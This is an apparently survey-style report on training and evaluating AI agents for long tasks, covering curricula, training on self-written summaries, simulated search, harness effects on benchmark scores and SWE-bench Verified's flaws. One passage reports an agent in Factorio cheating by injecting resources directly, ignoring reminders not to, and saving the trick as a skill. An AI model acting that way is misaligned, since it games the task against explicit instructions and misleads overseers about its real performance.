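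The two-hour limit made most runs end at the same time, so a queue built up at the grader while the machines running the agents sat idle. Liu and colleagues solved this by starting the next round of runs before grading had finished.

Grading is difficult too. A program can compare a pivot table with a reference solution, but two good reproductions of a paper may share almost no code, and two good quarterly reports may also have little in common. PaperBench, the benchmark for reproducing papers, uses detailed criteria written by each paper's authors, and a language model judges the code against them. For training, Liu and colleagues had an agent write the criteria from the paper and its official code, and used a cheaper open model as the judge.

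They checked the cheaper arrangement by grading three models with both it and the official one, and the ranking stayed the same. This is a weak test, because the models scored 13, 30 and 52 under the official arrangement, and almost any judge would rank models that far apart in the same order. The training judge also gave higher scores, by about 8 points for the best model. RL reinforces whatever the judge overrates, so this bias can matter much more in training than it does in a ranking.

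### Working up to long runs

A curriculum deals with rare success by starting with tasks that the model can sometimes finish. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) built one for workflows that span several services. In a typical example, the agent books a flight and a hotel, then has to reserve a restaurant that suits the arrival time, the hotel's location and the traveller's tastes. Such tasks take more work to build than separate ones because independently designed services may hold conflicting records. For example, the booking service and the map might list different addresses for the hotel. The software that generates the tasks has to reconcile such records first, so that any conflict left in a task is deliberate.

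The model starts with SFT on 800 single-service tasks. It then trains with RL on tasks that span two services in one line of business, then three or more, then several lines of business, and finally on tasks in which the agent must question a user. The average reference solution grows from about 5 steps to 14. Yu and colleagues kept a task only if an agent solved it in at least two of five attempts. Most of the reward is for partial progress, with up to 0.85 for the checks a run passes, 0.10 for complete success and at most 0.05 for efficiency. A run that passes 90% of its checks and breaks no rules earns about 0.77, so the incentive to get the last check right is modest.

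With about 240 GPU-hours of RL each, training on the curriculum produced more complete successes at every level than training on a mixture of the same tasks. The two runs also differed in batch size and other settings, so task order may not explain the whole difference. The curriculum's short early tasks also allowed more attempts for the same computation, which is a different advantage from learning things in the right order.

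To train their model, Liu and colleagues first collected thousands of runs by a stronger one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The runs were far too long for their model's context window, so they cut each into overlapping pieces. Every piece begins with the task description and the part of the run in which the agent reads the paper, followed by one stretch of later work. The model can therefore learn to imitate turn 600, for example, while seeing the goal and the recent history but not the turns in between.

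RL followed in three stages, with time limits of two, four and six hours. The judge can score whatever code exists when time runs out, so an unfinished run still gets some reward. The table gives the average PaperBench score after each stage of training.

| Stage of training | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General SFT | 38.6 |
| SFT on split runs | 55.9 |
| RL with a two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| RL with a four-hour limit | 58.7 |
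| RL with a six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitating the split runs accounted for 17 of the 24 points gained. It also lengthened the agent's average run from 115 turns to 733, and from an hour and a half to almost nine hours. Liu and colleagues credit the later gains to the rising time limits, but each stage also added training, and they did not give a comparison model the same amount of training with the limit kept at two hours. The student still scored below its teacher's 69.8.

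RL on this one kind of very long task helped only a little on other tasks. The model solved 314 of 500 problems on SWE-bench Verified, up from 304 before RL, and 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7. On a security benchmark, its successes rose from 15 to 23 out of 300. In 22 machine-learning competitions, it won two medals, up from one, but neither was in the competition where it had won a medal before RL.

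### Training the model's own summaries

Splitting works for recorded runs, but a working agent usually has to continue from its own summary once its context window is full. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, showed how much the summary matters by keeping the same model working on SWE-bench Verified and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate was 49.0 per cent with one summariser and 55.5 per cent with another.

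They therefore made summarising part of the training. When the context window is nearly full, the agent summarises its progress and continues with the summary and its two most recent turns, up to three times per run. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the work. Each task gets one attempt instead of a group, so no attempt has to wait for the slowest in its group. A second network, called a critic, predicts from each point in the run how well the run will turn out, and the difference between prediction and result is the advantage.

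Summaries also distort the timing of the reward. The software trains on each segment between summaries separately, and if it places the final reward at the end of every segment, an early action looks much closer to success than it was. Li and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the advantage in earlier segments:

corrected advantage = (γλ)^N × advantage within the segment

Here N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, and γλ is slightly below 1. Without the correction, the larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4 to 63.0.

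The table shows success rates in per cent for a 30-billion-parameter and a 106-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified (SWE) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (TB).

| Training | Summaries in the test | 30B, SWE | 30B, TB | 106B, SWE | 106B, TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | No | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| No RL | Yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| RL within one context window | No | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
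| RL within one context window | Yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| RL across summaries, no reward for writing them | Yes | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| RL across summaries, with that reward | Yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Ordinary RL raised the smaller model's score on software tasks by 5 points when each attempt had to fit in one context window. When the harness let the model summarise its work and continue, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one. The larger model kept its gains. So training on runs that fit in one window doesn't reliably prepare a model to continue its own work from a summary.

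Training across summaries worked better in every case, and seeing more text doesn't fully explain the gain. Li and colleagues also trained the larger model without summaries, using a window of 160,000 tokens, twice the usual size. With that window, it scored 64.0 on SWE-bench Verified, below the 66.4 that the model trained across summaries scored when it used them. But the model trained across summaries scored only 61.8 with the long window, so part of what it learned was specific to working with summaries.

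The smaller differences are uncertain because the SWE-bench figures come from 200 tasks and the Terminal-Bench figures from 89, and the repeated tests used the same trained models. Still, the developer Z.ai used Li and colleagues' method in training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter open model.

The final reward still gives only vague guidance on how to write a good summary. As *RECAP* (2026) points out, the effect of one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries, so a good summary can precede a failure it did not cause. *RECAP* proposes adding a reward that measures each summary's effect directly.

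### Learning across a series of tasks

If a job consists of several tasks with their own results, the rewards don't become rarer as the job gets longer. Chen and colleagues make use of this in *Connect the Dots*, whose version of FrozenLake hides which way each button moves the player. With S games in a series, the credit for game j is the average result of that game and all later ones:

R_j = (r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S) / (S − j + 1)

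In a series of four games, only a quarter of the credit for the first game comes from its own result. An agent that loses the first game while finding out what the buttons do, then wins the other three, gets 0.75 for the first game. An agent that wins the first by luck, learns nothing and loses the rest gets 0.25. Froger and colleagues' sequential RL gave 85 per cent of the credit to the current task, so failing one task to do better on later ones could never earn more credit than completing it. Giving more weight to later tasks suits an environment where the agent has something to discover, but it would be a poor choice for office work in which every task is for a client.

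Averaging also lets each game have its own reward. When Chen and colleagues instead summed the results into one reward for the whole series, the model did not learn FrozenLake effectively.

They extended the method to a 27-billion-parameter model and three harder problems: working out the equation behind a physical system, controlling a system with unknown properties, and finding low-cost routes across a grid with hidden costs. Before training, the model did worse on later grid tasks than on the first, apparently because its own notes and the partial map hindered it. After training, it improved over the series and came close to Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model run at low reasoning effort.

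Chen and colleagues' main experiments do not include a model trained on the same tasks one at a time, so they don't measure how much training on the series added. In the button game, the benefit is easy to see, because an agent that starts afresh can't know what the buttons do. The evidence outside such games is weaker. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose in a simulated command-line environment it had not trained in, but it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones.

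### Replacing slow tools

Simulation can reduce the cost of long runs. A research agent may make hundreds of web searches before it answers, and search companies charge for each one and limit how many a customer can make. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the live web with a local copy of relevant pages. A research agent explores a set of documents and writes questions with ways of checking the answers. The software then predicts what an agent in training might search for, fetches the matching pages from the web once, and stores them.

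Across three training environments, the simulation cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and search waiting time from 186 seconds per run to 0.8. Training in the simulation raised the agent's average accuracy on the real web from 27.5 per cent to 38.2, compared with 35.4 for training on live searches. The finished 4-billion-parameter model, trained through RL alone without imitating a teacher, averaged 49.3 on ten research benchmarks, almost 10 points more than the best earlier open research agent.

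Using the same questions with a fixed collection of pages, such as Wikipedia, gave worse results. A weaker search engine produced a better agent than a stronger one, apparently because the agent learned to keep searching, so a perfect imitation of a tool may not be the best one to train with.

Search is relatively easy to simulate because the agent only reads information. In the quarterly report task, the agent also changes records and sends messages, and a simulated accounting system has to respond to those changes as the real one would.

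### What does the whole add to the parts?

All these methods make training on long tasks possible, but whether it is worth the effort depends on what the same effort would have achieved on short tasks. Few experiments include that comparison. The closest is by Yu and colleagues, who gave two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model the same SFT, then used RL to train one on single-service tasks and the other on tasks that span several services. The first three columns of figures give scores on outside benchmarks, and the last three measure how the models worked, all in per cent.

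| Training | τ²-Bench | DeepPlanning | Claw-Eval | Used earlier results correctly | Completed later steps | Met all goals together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 1.7 | 14.4 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| SFT only | 8.5 | 3.3 | 16.9 | 8.3 | 18.3 | 1.7 |
| RL on single services | 8.8 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| RL across services | 11.5 | 7.5 | 20.0 | 11.7 | 33.3 | 8.3 |

RL on single services made the model more likely to complete later steps but less likely to use earlier results correctly. This would be expected if separate tasks teach a model to do each step but not to use the results of one step in another. RL across services improved both.

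The numbers behind this pattern are small. The gap is about one task in 120 on DeepPlanning and nine in 195 on Claw-Eval, while on τ²-Bench the training across services only restored the untrained model's score. The percentages in the last three columns would all fit a sample of 60, which would make the result for "met all goals together" five successes against none. Yu and colleagues also do not report how much RL the single-service model received, and tasks that span several services tend to be longer. The effect of dependence therefore can't be separated from that of length or additional practice.

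Training across services carried over to new combinations. On pairs of services that had never appeared together in training, the 8B model's success rate rose by 16 points, compared with 28 points on familiar pairs. A developer may therefore not need to train on every combination that an office uses. The models also passed a larger share of checks on workflows of up to 28 steps, twice the length of the longest in training, though this does not measure how many workflows they finished.

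### A few long examples or many short ones?

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger but looser comparison. Its system, TerminalHorizon, generates long command-line tasks based on professional work. Another agent then attempts each draft task, and the record often shows that the task is easier than it looks. In one example, the agent was supposed to write a core function, but the environment already contained it, so the agent only had to change a constant. TerminalHorizon rebuilds such tasks so that the agent has to do the intended work. It then extends accepted tasks with requirements that build on the agent's earlier results.

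Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate 2,852 runs on these tasks, averaging 53 turns each. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 41.6 to 55.8 per cent. With the same harness, the same base model reached 49.4 per cent after training on RST, a set of 327,200 shorter runs, and 52.8 per cent after training on Terminal-Universe, a set of 32,000 runs whose length Zou and colleagues do not give.

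RST's tasks took about 11 turns each when Zou and colleagues re-ran a sample with their own teacher model. If that is typical, RST contained more than twenty times as many turns in total as the long runs, yet it produced a weaker agent. The amount of practice therefore can't explain the long runs' advantage. Differences in quality might explain it, because the sets' makers designed tasks and selected runs differently, and Zou and colleagues didn't train a model on short runs of matching quality. The margin over Terminal-Universe is also under three tasks out of 89.

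Imitation may get around the problem of rare success. Zou and colleagues kept 93 per cent of the teacher's runs as training examples, although the teacher completed only half of the tasks in a sample of 100. If that pass rate holds for the whole set, at least two-fifths of the examples came from failed runs. An outcome reward would penalise every step of a failed run, but a student that imitates the run can still learn from the steps the teacher did well.

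The trained model also handled open-ended work differently. Zou and colleagues gave it and the original model 12 hours for each of four research problems. The trained model used the full time on all four and scored higher on each. The original model stopped after 12 minutes on one problem and within about 80 minutes on two others. On the fourth, planning routes for a warehouse robot, it worked for more than 11 hours and found a solution nearly as good as the trained model's. It then made changes that worsened the solution, and submitted a version that cost over 60 per cent more. An agent can seldom lose good work this way in a short task. However, each model ran only once on each problem, so these results are better read as examples than as measurements of the difference.

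### Does the cost of training grow with the length of the task?

The horizon length hypothesis, an older argument in AI forecasting, holds that the computation needed to learn a task grows with its "horizon length". Here the term means the time before the learner gets feedback, not the number of dependent steps. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research at Epoch, compares balancing a pole, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. The company's horizon could be up to 100 million times as long.

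Such factors can greatly change a forecast. In the discussion of the Epoch summary, a commenter roughly reconstructs Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI. The commenter multiplies 10^16 operations per second of experience by 10^5 seconds per feedback loop (a little over a day) and by 10^14 loops, which gives 10^35 operations. If loops of one second were enough, the total would be 10^30, or 100,000 times less.

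Transfer from short tasks weakens the argument because a developer can train mostly on tasks with quick feedback and only a little on long ones. Suppose a long example costs 1,000 times as much as a short one. If 1 per cent of the examples have to be long, training costs about 11 times as much as with short examples alone, not 1,000 times. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* therefore concludes, with low confidence, that multiplying by the full length of the task overestimates the cost. It adds that horizon length is hard to measure, because even leading teams' experiments on how training scales have given noisy and probably wrong results. In the discussion, its author also suggests that much of the feedback that teaches someone to run a company probably arrives far sooner than months or years.

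TerminalHorizon fits this revised view because fewer than 3,000 long examples made a large difference to a model whose earlier training was mostly next-token prediction, which gives immediate feedback. But models evidently still need some long training. Further practice on single tasks did not improve Muse Glimmer's performance in long sessions, and RL within one context window did not help the 30-billion-parameter model once it had to work from summaries. Forecasters who assume that agents must train on every long task in full will probably predict capable agents too late, while those who extrapolate from short tasks alone may predict them too early.

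## How much of the performance comes from the software around the model?

A harness can split a long workflow into pieces as short as the tasks in a task bank, so a model may produce a quarterly report without having learned to carry out a long job. The effect of the harness on performance varies greatly. On coding tasks, replacing one well-made harness with another usually changes a model's score by a few points at most, but in a set of puzzle games, a different harness raised one model's score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent, mainly by letting it keep its earlier reasoning.

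### How a harness turns a long task into short ones

Suppose an agent produces the report in a harness with every common aid. The harness first prompts the model to write a plan: collect, reconcile, build, check, send. The model then only has to read the next line of the plan, so it doesn't need to keep track of the goal through hundreds of steps. But if the plan leaves out a region, the report will too. Models can also stick to a bad plan. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach.

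The harness can also give each stage to a fresh copy of the model, called a subagent, which sees only its own instructions and files. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Prime Intellect's open-source harness of the same name, in which the main model starts subagents by calling a function in a Python session. The subagent that reconciles the figures never sees the leftover material from the collecting stage, so it doesn't need to be good at ignoring it. A similar reduction in what the agent saw rescued the small model's performance on sixteen-step table workflows. However, if the main model leaves out the fact that one office restated its March figures, the subagent has no way to find out.

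When the main model's context window fills up, compaction summarizes the conversation. The model then doesn't have to find one fact in a very long conversation, but it loses any detail the summary omits. Prime Agent reduces that risk by saving the full history on disk, where the model can search it, but this only helps if the model detects that something may be missing.

Notes on disk store what the agent needs to remember between stages and sessions, but they also preserve mistakes and bad habits. In one of Karten and colleagues' runs, an agent playing Factorio, a game about building factories, found commands that put resources directly into its machines. It used them despite reminders not to cheat and saved the trick as a reusable skill.

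Tests with retries make up for a model's failure to notice its own errors. If each of the five stages succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole report succeeds 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, of the time. Suppose that a program tests every stage and the harness repeats a failed stage once. Each stage then succeeds with probability

1 − 0.2² = 0.96

and the whole report succeeds 82 per cent of the time. If the test catches only half of the failures, the figure is 53 per cent. Few stages of office work come with a reliable test, so the agent often has to invent its own. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found that many failures happen at the very end of a run, when an agent takes its own check as proof that it has finished.

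Finally, the harness can make several attempts and choose the best, which compensates for inconsistency. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time produces at least one good report in five attempts 83 per cent of the time. But if the harness can't tell good reports from bad ones, success stays at 30 per cent. METR's harness Triframe applies the same idea to single actions. Several copies of the model propose an action, other copies rate the proposals, and the harness carries out only the best one. Discarded proposals have no effect, whereas five attempts at emailing a client could send the client five emails.

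With all these aids, the model mostly works on short pieces of the job in a fairly clean context, which is what a task bank trains it to do. But the pieces still depend on each other, and someone has to divide the job correctly.

### Keeping the model and changing the harness

An agent's score varies from run to run, so a difference between two harnesses means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) makes that comparison for seven models and three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and ends the run if the history outgrows the context window. Claude Code and OpenCode add file tools, long instructions and compaction.

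On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, the same as repeating a run with nothing changed. The harnesses' average scores across the seven models differed by no more than 1.5 points. On 445 easier tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Some models did score differently depending on the harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the easier tasks, probably because OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches the output limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, but only about 2 points higher on the others. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10 per cent more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times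 as much.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 repaired tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Depending on the harness, GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6 and 96.6 per cent and Kimi K3 between 96.0 and 97.7. Only Inkling's score varied much, from 84.1 to 91.6. Differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7 per cent and the harness 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest was variation between runs. With two of the models scoring close to 100 per cent, neither the model nor the harness could make much difference. Token use varied more between harnesses. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi harness and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

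Software tasks of this kind may be too short to need much help from a harness, but METR also found no clear advantage for commercial harnesses on its time-horizon tasks. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. When METR repeatedly resampled the results for Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of samples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's harness Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent of samples. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR points out that companies design these products for use with a person who checks in, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help even though no user was present.

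### Harder tasks and larger differences

Li and colleagues found much larger effects on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a harder successor to the command-line benchmark described earlier. They ran five models in the same four harnesses, and also ran Claude and GPT in their developers' own harnesses. The table shows how many tasks each combination of model and harness solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
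|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | – |

Claude scored higher than GPT in OpenHands but lower in the other three shared harnesses, so their ranking depends on which harness a tester uses. Each task counted only once, so Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands could be chance. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Claude completed 17 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenHands, a drop of 27 points that is harder to attribute to chance.

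Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved five fewer tasks. In Pi, Opus 5 cost $20.28 per task and solved half as many tasks as Astra.

The causes Li and colleagues identified have little to do with planning or memory. Pi sets no time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs across Terminal-Bench 4 and another benchmark hung on a final command that never finished. OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating a failing action. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi was resending an edit without the text to be inserted. When a response hits the output limit, openJiuwen prompts the model to continue, and 48 of the 100 runs it resumed this way later earned some credit.

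Li and colleagues also examined 192 signals that something had gone wrong in a sample of paired runs. The model itself started the response in 180 cases. The model therefore did most of the repair work, but it could repair only the failures that the harness reported in a usable form. This means that the share of mistakes an agent repairs, r in the earlier formula for recovery, depends on both the model and the harness.

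Faulty tasks may account for up to about half of the most quoted performance gap between harnesses, which comes from the older Terminal-Bench 2.0. On that version, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 per cent in Claude Code and 81.8 per cent in another harness, ForgeCode, according to Daniel Vaughan's blog post *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026). In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. The same model in Claude Code then scored 70.1 per cent, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. How much of the gap the faulty tasks explain depends on how much ForgeCode would also have gained from the repairs.

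### Keeping the harness and changing the model

Changing the model usually matters more than changing the harness, the software around it. Liu and Han cite the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, on which one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 points. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the mini-SWE-agent harness scored 52.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5.

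The survey also suggests that harness choice matters less for newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent across six harnesses, while Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6 per cent in OpenHands. However, the range across two harnesses would usually be narrower than the range across six.

Among the leading models, the choice of harness can affect scores more than the choice of model. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol within two points of each other in the same harness, Terminus 2. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2 per cent in Terminus 2 and 83.4 in Codex.

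### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

All these coding harnesses let the model see its earlier work, at least until the context window fills up, so comparing them can't show what happens when a model loses its earlier reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with unfamiliar two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

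ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) on 24 July that Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. Less than two weeks later, Karten and colleagues reported 95.5 per cent for the same model in their harness, Prime Agent. They say the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness, because they took the other scores from published results. Their own runs in Claude Code and Codex had scored below the published figures.

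The Prime Agent figure also comes from the best run on the public games. Using the best run makes little difference, since Agentpedia gives the median run as 95.24 per cent. Using the public games may matter more, since GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8 per cent but it reached 13.3 per cent on the public games in the same official harness. That difference is unlikely to explain Opus 5's gain of 65 points. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that another general-purpose harness reached 99.95 per cent with Opus 5, so the gain is not limited to Prime Agent.

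ARC Prize later ran a cleaner comparison on games that are not public. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
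|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

The adapter gives the model its own earlier thoughts but no strategy for the games. When the model had those thoughts, the amount of reasoning per move hardly affected its score, presumably because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move.

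OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already given this explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its account.

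OpenAI trains its models with both settings switched on. The Standard harness therefore tests them under conditions they weren't trained for, and part of the gain from the adapter comes from removing that mismatch. ARC-AGI-3 thus suggests that a model's long-horizon skill can depend on conditions like those in its training, but it is poor evidence that harnesses supply long-horizon skills that models lack.

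Prime Agent's advantage was also much smaller on other tasks. On eight of nine long-context tests, Opus 5's scores in Prime Agent and Claude Code differed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the ninth, a test of long reasoning, it scored 0.722 in Prime Agent and 0.558 in Claude Code. In multi-day attempts to speed up the training of a small language model, Karten and colleagues found that the harness's effect on the final records was small compared with the noise. The harness did change how the agents worked. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code, perhaps because DeepSeek's own harness has a similar way of running code.

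### Help during training that disappears at the test

Researchers can also test whether help teaches a model anything by removing it. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) had the environment provide help during RL, then tested the models without it. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on ScienceWorld and on the multi-turn tasks of BFCLv3. In the first half of training, the environment sometimes suggested an action early in an episode, such as entering the laboratory to look for materials. In the second half, it sometimes added information later in the episode, such as how far the task had progressed.

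Models trained with this help scored an average of 2.82 points higher in the ordinary environments than models given the same RL without it. On ScienceWorld they scored higher in all six combinations of model size and RL method, by 1.6 to 7.0 points. So some of the benefit remained in the model, though not much. Yuan and colleagues tested the models every five training steps and recorded the best result, which makes the smaller differences less reliable.

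They also checked whether the models had learned from the additional information. During training, the file-system tools had sometimes reported the current folder along with their normal output. The 4B model became increasingly likely to predict these reports, even in the ordinary environment. It may have learned to keep track of the folder, or only what the messages look like.

Help of this kind may sometimes hurt performance. With one RL method, the 4B model's score fell from 41 to 34 per cent on requests that lacked a necessary detail, where the agent should not simply carry on. Yuan and colleagues suspect that models used to guidance become too ready to act. But the 8B model, trained with a different RL method, gained 7 points on the same test, so the evidence is mixed. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the models never earned a reward even with the help, so they had nothing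 to learn from. A hint about the next action may be enough only when a model is within a few steps of succeeding.

### Do gains from a harness count as capability?

In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues describe measuring how much of the performance comes from the model and how much from the harness, the software around it, as one of the field's most important unsolved measurement problems. Part of the disagreement is about what a score should measure.

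Some argue that a harness can hide what a model hasn't learned. If the model produces a good report only because someone else divided the job into five stages, it may fail when a job needs a different division. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness partly for this reason. It holds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to keep in its notes. Some evidence suggests that skills can be tied to a harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower in another, while the original models' scores varied far less.

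The opposing view is that the joint result is what counts, because the model and harness do the work together. An accountant who uses a checklist, a spreadsheet and last quarter's notes is still good at accounting. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they did remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, which the Standard harness only partly allows. Models also increasingly learn to use a harness during training. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a system that runs RL inside existing harnesses. The same model gained 0.6 points from training in its developer's own harness and 22.6 points from training in Codex. Karten and colleagues expect new long-horizon abilities to come mainly from developing models and harnesses together, because current models leave many of Prime Agent's features unused.

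According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but it doesn't reveal what the model learned, because a general-purpose harness can still make up for a skill the model lacks.

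The joint result of model and harness matters most to a company that wants its quarterly reports done. But it can be misleading evidence of what task-bank training teaches, because a better harness could raise the score on whole workflows without any change in the model. Safety evaluators need to consider both the model and the harness. Someone who tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only in the official harness would have seen about a third of the score it reached in Prime Agent less than two weeks later.

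Testing how agents handle an unexpected change in the job could help decide between the positions. Suppose the finance director redefines revenue after the agent has built the report, so the agent has to redo stages it has already marked as complete. If an elaborate harness loses its advantage over a simple loop in such cases, it was supplying a fixed procedure that the model could not have worked out on its own. If the advantage persists in workflows that the harness's designers never considered, the model and harness together have a general ability. Training the model on whole workflows would provide further evidence. If the harness then improves performance less than before, it was probably making up for a skill that the model could learn. If it improves performance more, the model has learned to use the harness.

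Existing comparisons provide only weak evidence on whether better models depend less on their harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. The higher a model's average score, the less the harness affected how often it earned most of the credit for a task (correlation −0.73). The correlation between a model's average score and the harness's effect on how often it earned full credit was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. Stronger models may therefore depend less on the harness to get most of a job right, but not to get all of it right, as a quarterly report requires.

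## What do rising benchmark scores show about whole workflows?

Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public software tasks, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Part of that rise comes from better programming. But a score can also rise because the answers were in the models' training data, because developers trained the models on similar tasks, because the grader accepts bad work, or because a company published the best of many results. Even without these problems, a higher score shows improvement only at the kind of task in the benchmark, which usually starts with a clear request and ends before anyone has to maintain the result.

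### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and that nothing else broke. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024 by having engineers filter 1,699 older problems, and AI developers soon quoted their scores at most major model launches.

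On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems themselves. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

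In about 49 problems, only one particular implementation could pass the tests. For example, one report is a request for a tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, which isn't mentioned in the report, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In about 26 others, the tests covered features missing from the report. One report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests check the fixes for three.

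These faults lower scores, so on their own they can't produce a misleading rise. Scores can rise misleadingly when a model has already seen the answer in training, because it can then meet requirements missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it had already learned the parameter from around version 4.1 of the web framework Django. Even a better programmer would probably have failed without knowing about it.

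Those 31 problems make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, about as much as the top score had gained in six months. They may not be the problems that produced the gain, but the gain was small enough that memory alone could account for it.

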